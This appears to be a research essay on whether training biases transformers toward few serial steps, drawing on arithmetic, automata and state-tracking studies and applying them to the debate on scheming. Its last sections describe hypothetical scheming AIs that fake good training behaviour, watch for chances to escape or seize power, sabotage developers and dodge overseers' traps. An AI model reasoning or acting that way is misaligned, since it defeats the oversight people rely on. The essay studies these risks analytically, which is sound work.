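Width here is the length of the residual stream vector. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so for a text of 8,192 tokens this gives 32 × (48 + 13 + 17), or about 2,500 steps. Doubling the number of layers would double the figure, but doubling the width would add only 5 per cent. Developers can therefore give a model much more room for parallel rules while hardly lengthening its chains of computation. Redwood Research finds that depth in open models has grown slowly, and that developers have added serial steps mainly through written reasoning. Some of the apparent bias may come from the model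 shapes that developers choose.

Researchers could test this explanation by training models of different depths on the same text. If models use heuristics because they have too few layers, deeper models should switch to serial methods. If training prefers few steps, deeper models should keep the heuristics and finish early. Csordás and colleagues found neither pattern in their two Qwen models, since the deeper one seemed to spread similar work over more layers. This counts against a shortage of layers as the whole explanation, but also against a preference for few steps, which would be unlikely to spread the same work over more layers. They also found that, among 132 open models, deeper ones generally performed better, even after accounting for other differences in scale.

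*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports a pattern that looks more like saving computation. On multiple-choice questions, models identify the valid options in early layers and choose between them in later ones, and the paper concludes that easier tasks finish in earlier layers. However, a model has to identify the options before it can choose one, so some of this order may come from the task itself.

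A second alternative is that gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting its weights in small steps, favours changes that lower the loss immediately. Suppose a model has to choose among 1,000 equally likely answers. Its loss starts at about 10 bits. A rule that finds whether the answer is even halves the number of candidates and lowers the loss to 9 bits. A rule for the last digit lowers it to 6.6. Each rule lowers the loss by itself, but a mechanism that takes one from the tens after a borrow is of little use until the model can subtract the tens digits. The model could therefore learn narrow rules even if a complete procedure would be just as quick to run.

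The gradual formation of Pythia's heuristics fits this account. So does the 2025 study in which a small transformer learned to multiply, without extra layers, once researchers rewarded it for representing intermediate totals. A direct test would change which partial solutions training rewards while keeping the network and the final task the same. If a speed bias determines the outcome, the network should still learn the same method.

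The remaining alternative is that the models had to answer in one token. The experiments required this, but training text often does too, because equations like "226 − 68 = 158" usually appear without any working. Researchers could separate this explanation from a speed bias by putting the working before the answer in the training text, or by letting a trained model choose whether to write it. A model that strongly preferred few steps would still answer immediately. Reasoning models instead write at length when this makes them more accurate, so the reward for correct answers overrides any preference for speed.

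### Parallel shortcuts that are exact

A parallel method isn't necessarily a rough one. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied systems that have a limited number of states and update their state with every input. The obvious way to simulate such a system is to apply the updates in order:

new state = rule(old state, input)

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" defines a shortcut as a network that computes every state of an automaton correctly with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the number of inputs. To exclude giant lookup tables, the paper looks for shortcuts whose width also stays manageable.

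The simplest example is a light switch. The light starts off, a 1 means that someone presses the switch, and a 0 means that nobody does. After the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, there are three ways to find out whether the light is on:

| Method | Working | Rounds for 8 inputs | Rounds for 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | on, on, off, on, on, off, off, on | 8 | 1,024 |
| Combining neighbours | flip, stay, flip, flip; then flip, stay; then flip | 3 | 10 |
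| Counting | five presses, an odd number, so on | 1 layer | 1 layer |

A transformer can do the counting in a single layer. An attention head weights all eight inputs equally and so computes the fraction that are presses, which is five eighths. The MLP converts this to a count of five and classifies it as odd. The method is exact and saves serial steps, but it uses more neurons because the MLP has to encode whether each possible count is odd or even, which for 1,024 inputs means 1,025 cases.

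Liu and colleagues prove that combining neighbours works for every system of this kind, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Many systems, including the light switch, need only a fixed number of layers. No fixed number is enough for a system that can shuffle five objects into any order, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every system, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Even a 16-layer network can't apply 100 updates one at a time, so the experiment shows that training can find shortcuts when the step-by-step method isn't available. It doesn't show that training prefers them.

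The shortcuts failed on unfamiliar data. In the light-switch task, half the training inputs were presses on average, so more than 70 presses occurred in fewer than one sequence in 10,000. Accuracy fell when the share of presses changed, on rare counts, and on longer sequences. Counting presses is a correct method, but the network had probably not learned what to do with some of the counts. People expect the same failures from heuristics, so failure on unusual problems is weak evidence that a model has no algorithm.

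Transformers learned to update the state step by step when the training text included intermediate states and they paid more attention to recent tokens. They then stayed accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with different shares of presses. This supports the third explanation, since transformers learned a serial method when they could write down its steps.

### How models keep track of shuffled objects

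In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) test more closely which method training selects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. A model could apply the shuffles one by one, or repeatedly combine neighbouring shuffles, which takes seven rounds for 100 shuffles. With three objects, a third method needs only a fixed number of layers, however many shuffles there are.

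To tell these methods apart, the researchers changed the first shuffle, then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence, one layer at a time. If a model combines neighbouring shuffles, each position should summarise about twice as many shuffles in each successive layer, so the restored part would have to roughly double in length with each layer to have an effect. The researchers found this pattern, and no sign of step-by-step updating or the fixed-depth method.

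Some models combined the shuffles directly. The others first computed the parity of the whole sequence, meaning whether it amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps, and then combined shuffles to find the exact order. Knowing the parity rules out half the possible orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. Models without this parity heuristic generally did better on longer sequences and tended to learn faster.

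These results don't fit a simple preference for few serial steps. If training minimised serial steps, the models with three objects should have found the fixed-depth method. The parity heuristic also saved no rounds overall, because the second stage still had to combine shuffles in the same way. However, the models were small and were trained on a single task. The main one, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers, so it could not have applied 100 shuffles one by one.

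The type of method a model learned depended heavily on its training history, and sometimes changing only the order of the examples switched it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the types. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended not to use the heuristic, but they adopted it if the researchers first trained them to predict parity. This is close to the test that would distinguish a speed bias from the step-by-step effects of gradient descent, and the result favours gradient descent.

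Whether the training route determines the result also affects the argument about deception. When training reaches much the same solution by any route, speed and simplicity are central to Hubinger's analysis. When the route determines the result, Hubinger sets them aside and asks how much each change improves performance along the way. If learning to scheme resembles learning to track shuffles, a small difference in speed may be little help in predicting which model training produces.

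### When no shortcut is available

How much serial work a problem needs depends on how its updates interact. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts problems with finitely many states into four classes. In the easiest, values never change once set. The second allows a variable to take a new stated value, the third allows limited interaction between variables, and the hardest has no restrictions. Even the hardest problems all have shortcuts of logarithmic depth.

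*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* concerns problems that appear to have no such shortcut. One example is Rule 110, which repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules describe the whole system. Yet there is no known general way to find a distant row without computing the rows in between. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no network of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. It is a standard conjecture that such problems exist, but no one has proved it.

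On problems of this kind, a model that saves serial steps will get some cases wrong, so a speed bias would have to compete with the training penalty for wrong answers. Arithmetic can't show which is stronger, because addition and multiplication both have exact shallow methods. A more informative experiment would use a task that a short chain of dependent steps solves exactly and a quick rule solves almost as accurately. If networks with plenty of spare layers still learned the quick rule, regardless of the order of training, that would be evidence for a speed bias.

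The theory's proponents acknowledge that it is a limited guide to practice, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem and many ordinary cases may be easy to solve in parallel. In their sudoku example, a solver can fill many squares of an easy puzzle independently, while in a hard puzzle each square may depend on others. An approximate answer may also be good enough, even when an exact one requires many steps.

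### What a scheming model would have to compute

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines "schemers" as AIs that do well in training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or other AIs. Such a model has to do reasoning that an honest model can skip. It must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking for a chance to escape or take over. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it needs further reasoning to avoid getting caught.

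Hubinger illustrates the extra reasoning that deception requires with a model whose goal is to get as many gold coins as possible in the long run. Before starting a task, it has to reason that it will get more coins if it survives training with its goal intact, and that it should therefore do what training rewards. A model whose goal is to do the task can start at once. But the deceptive model may be simpler to store, because it can infer what its developers want from its general knowledge of the world, whereas an honest model's weights have to specify the right goal or a reliable way of finding it. On this view, a preference for simplicity favours deception and a preference for speed counts against it.

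Carlsmith roughly compares the computation needed to decide to play along with the parameters needed to store a concept. If a model has 1,000 layers and performs up to 10,000 serial steps, and the decision takes ten of them, it uses 0.1 per cent of the computation available for the task. Storing a concept such as "honesty" might take a millionth of the model's parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why training would select more strongly for the second saving than for the first, which is a thousand times larger.

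The estimate depends on whether we measure the reasoning by depth or by number of operations. It allows ten reasoning steps per layer, but if each step needs a whole layer, ten steps take up 1 per cent of the depth of a 1,000-layer model and 8 per cent of a 120-layer one. The share of operations could be much smaller. If the reasoning used 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each of ten layers, as Llama's subtraction circuit does in each of its layers, it would use about 0.014 per cent of the neurons in a 1,000-layer model of that width. The other neurons could start on the task at the same time. Carlsmith acknowledges that the calculation may not hold for models that can do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task.

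### Do heuristics make scheming less likely?

Training apparently produced a shallow method for subtraction when a deeper one would have fitted. If training penalizes serial steps that strongly, the argument goes, it should also remove a chain of reasoning about power that doesn't improve performance. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a similar hope, that a strong enough preference for speed might "squeeze out" the extra thinking that deception requires. Models can also still do only limited reasoning without writing it out. GPT-6 Astra manages only about four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, so a ten-step plan would be hard to fit into one forward pass unless its steps were very familiar.

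Heuristics may more directly support what Carlsmith calls the "not your passion" argument. Someone who stacks bricks for a very long time out of love for the work may do it better than someone who does it for a distant reward, because they have many small habits and tastes suited to bricks. Similarly, a model with many narrow rules aimed directly at its task might outperform one that has to derive good behaviour from an unrelated goal. This argument doesn't require a speed bias, only a training process that collects useful local rules. But Carlsmith calls it speculative and gives it little weight. A schemer could also have the same rules for doing its tasks.

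Hubinger doubts that a speed bias can be relied on, since developers keep building larger models and these generally do better. Hubinger also cites an experiment on translation models of different sizes. The smallest models that could fit their training data almost perfectly had the worst accuracy on new data, which suggests that choosing the least computation leads to poor generalisation. But the experiment varied the size of the models' internal representation, so it is evidence about width rather than the number of serial steps. Carlsmith also mentions Rohin Shah's objection that current language models don't fit all their training data.

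Even if training favours speed, the extra reasoning that scheming requires may use too little computation to matter. Carlsmith thinks that scheming's speed disadvantage probably outweighs any advantage in simplicity, but that both could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training. A speed bias would have to be strong enough for a difference of perhaps 0.1 per cent to matter. The arithmetic results can't show that the bias is that strong, because nobody has measured how much computation the heuristics save or how much the saving helps in training.

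Deceptive behaviour could also become a heuristic that takes little computation. A model might reason once that it should do well in training and then store the conclusion, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-hop route. But Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the stored conclusion takes up parameters, which reduces the advantage in simplicity. He adds that once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training might keep it and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a model that no longer schemes.

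The search for a chance to escape is harder to replace with a simple rule. Carlsmith compares the model to someone planning a crime in a police state where officers constantly set traps. A narrow rule such as "act if nobody seems to be watching" would be quick, but it would probably fail on traps unlike those in training. Careful checking is more reliable but takes more computation, and a model that spends too much effort on it may do worse at its task.

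Written reasoning makes extra steps easier, since ten might take only a few sentences, but people or other AI systems could read them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through the text in an ordinary transformer. Limited depth may therefore help more by exposing a plan than by making it require too much computation. Looped models and models that reason in hidden vectors weaken this protection.

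Developers can also push models to use fewer serial steps by penalising long answers in training or limiting the time a model has. Carlsmith suggests time pressure as one way to discourage scheming, but warns that such measures must not make models much less capable. A length penalty applies to useful reasoning as well as scheming, and Redwood Research acknowledges that a strong one could make the written reasoning illegible.
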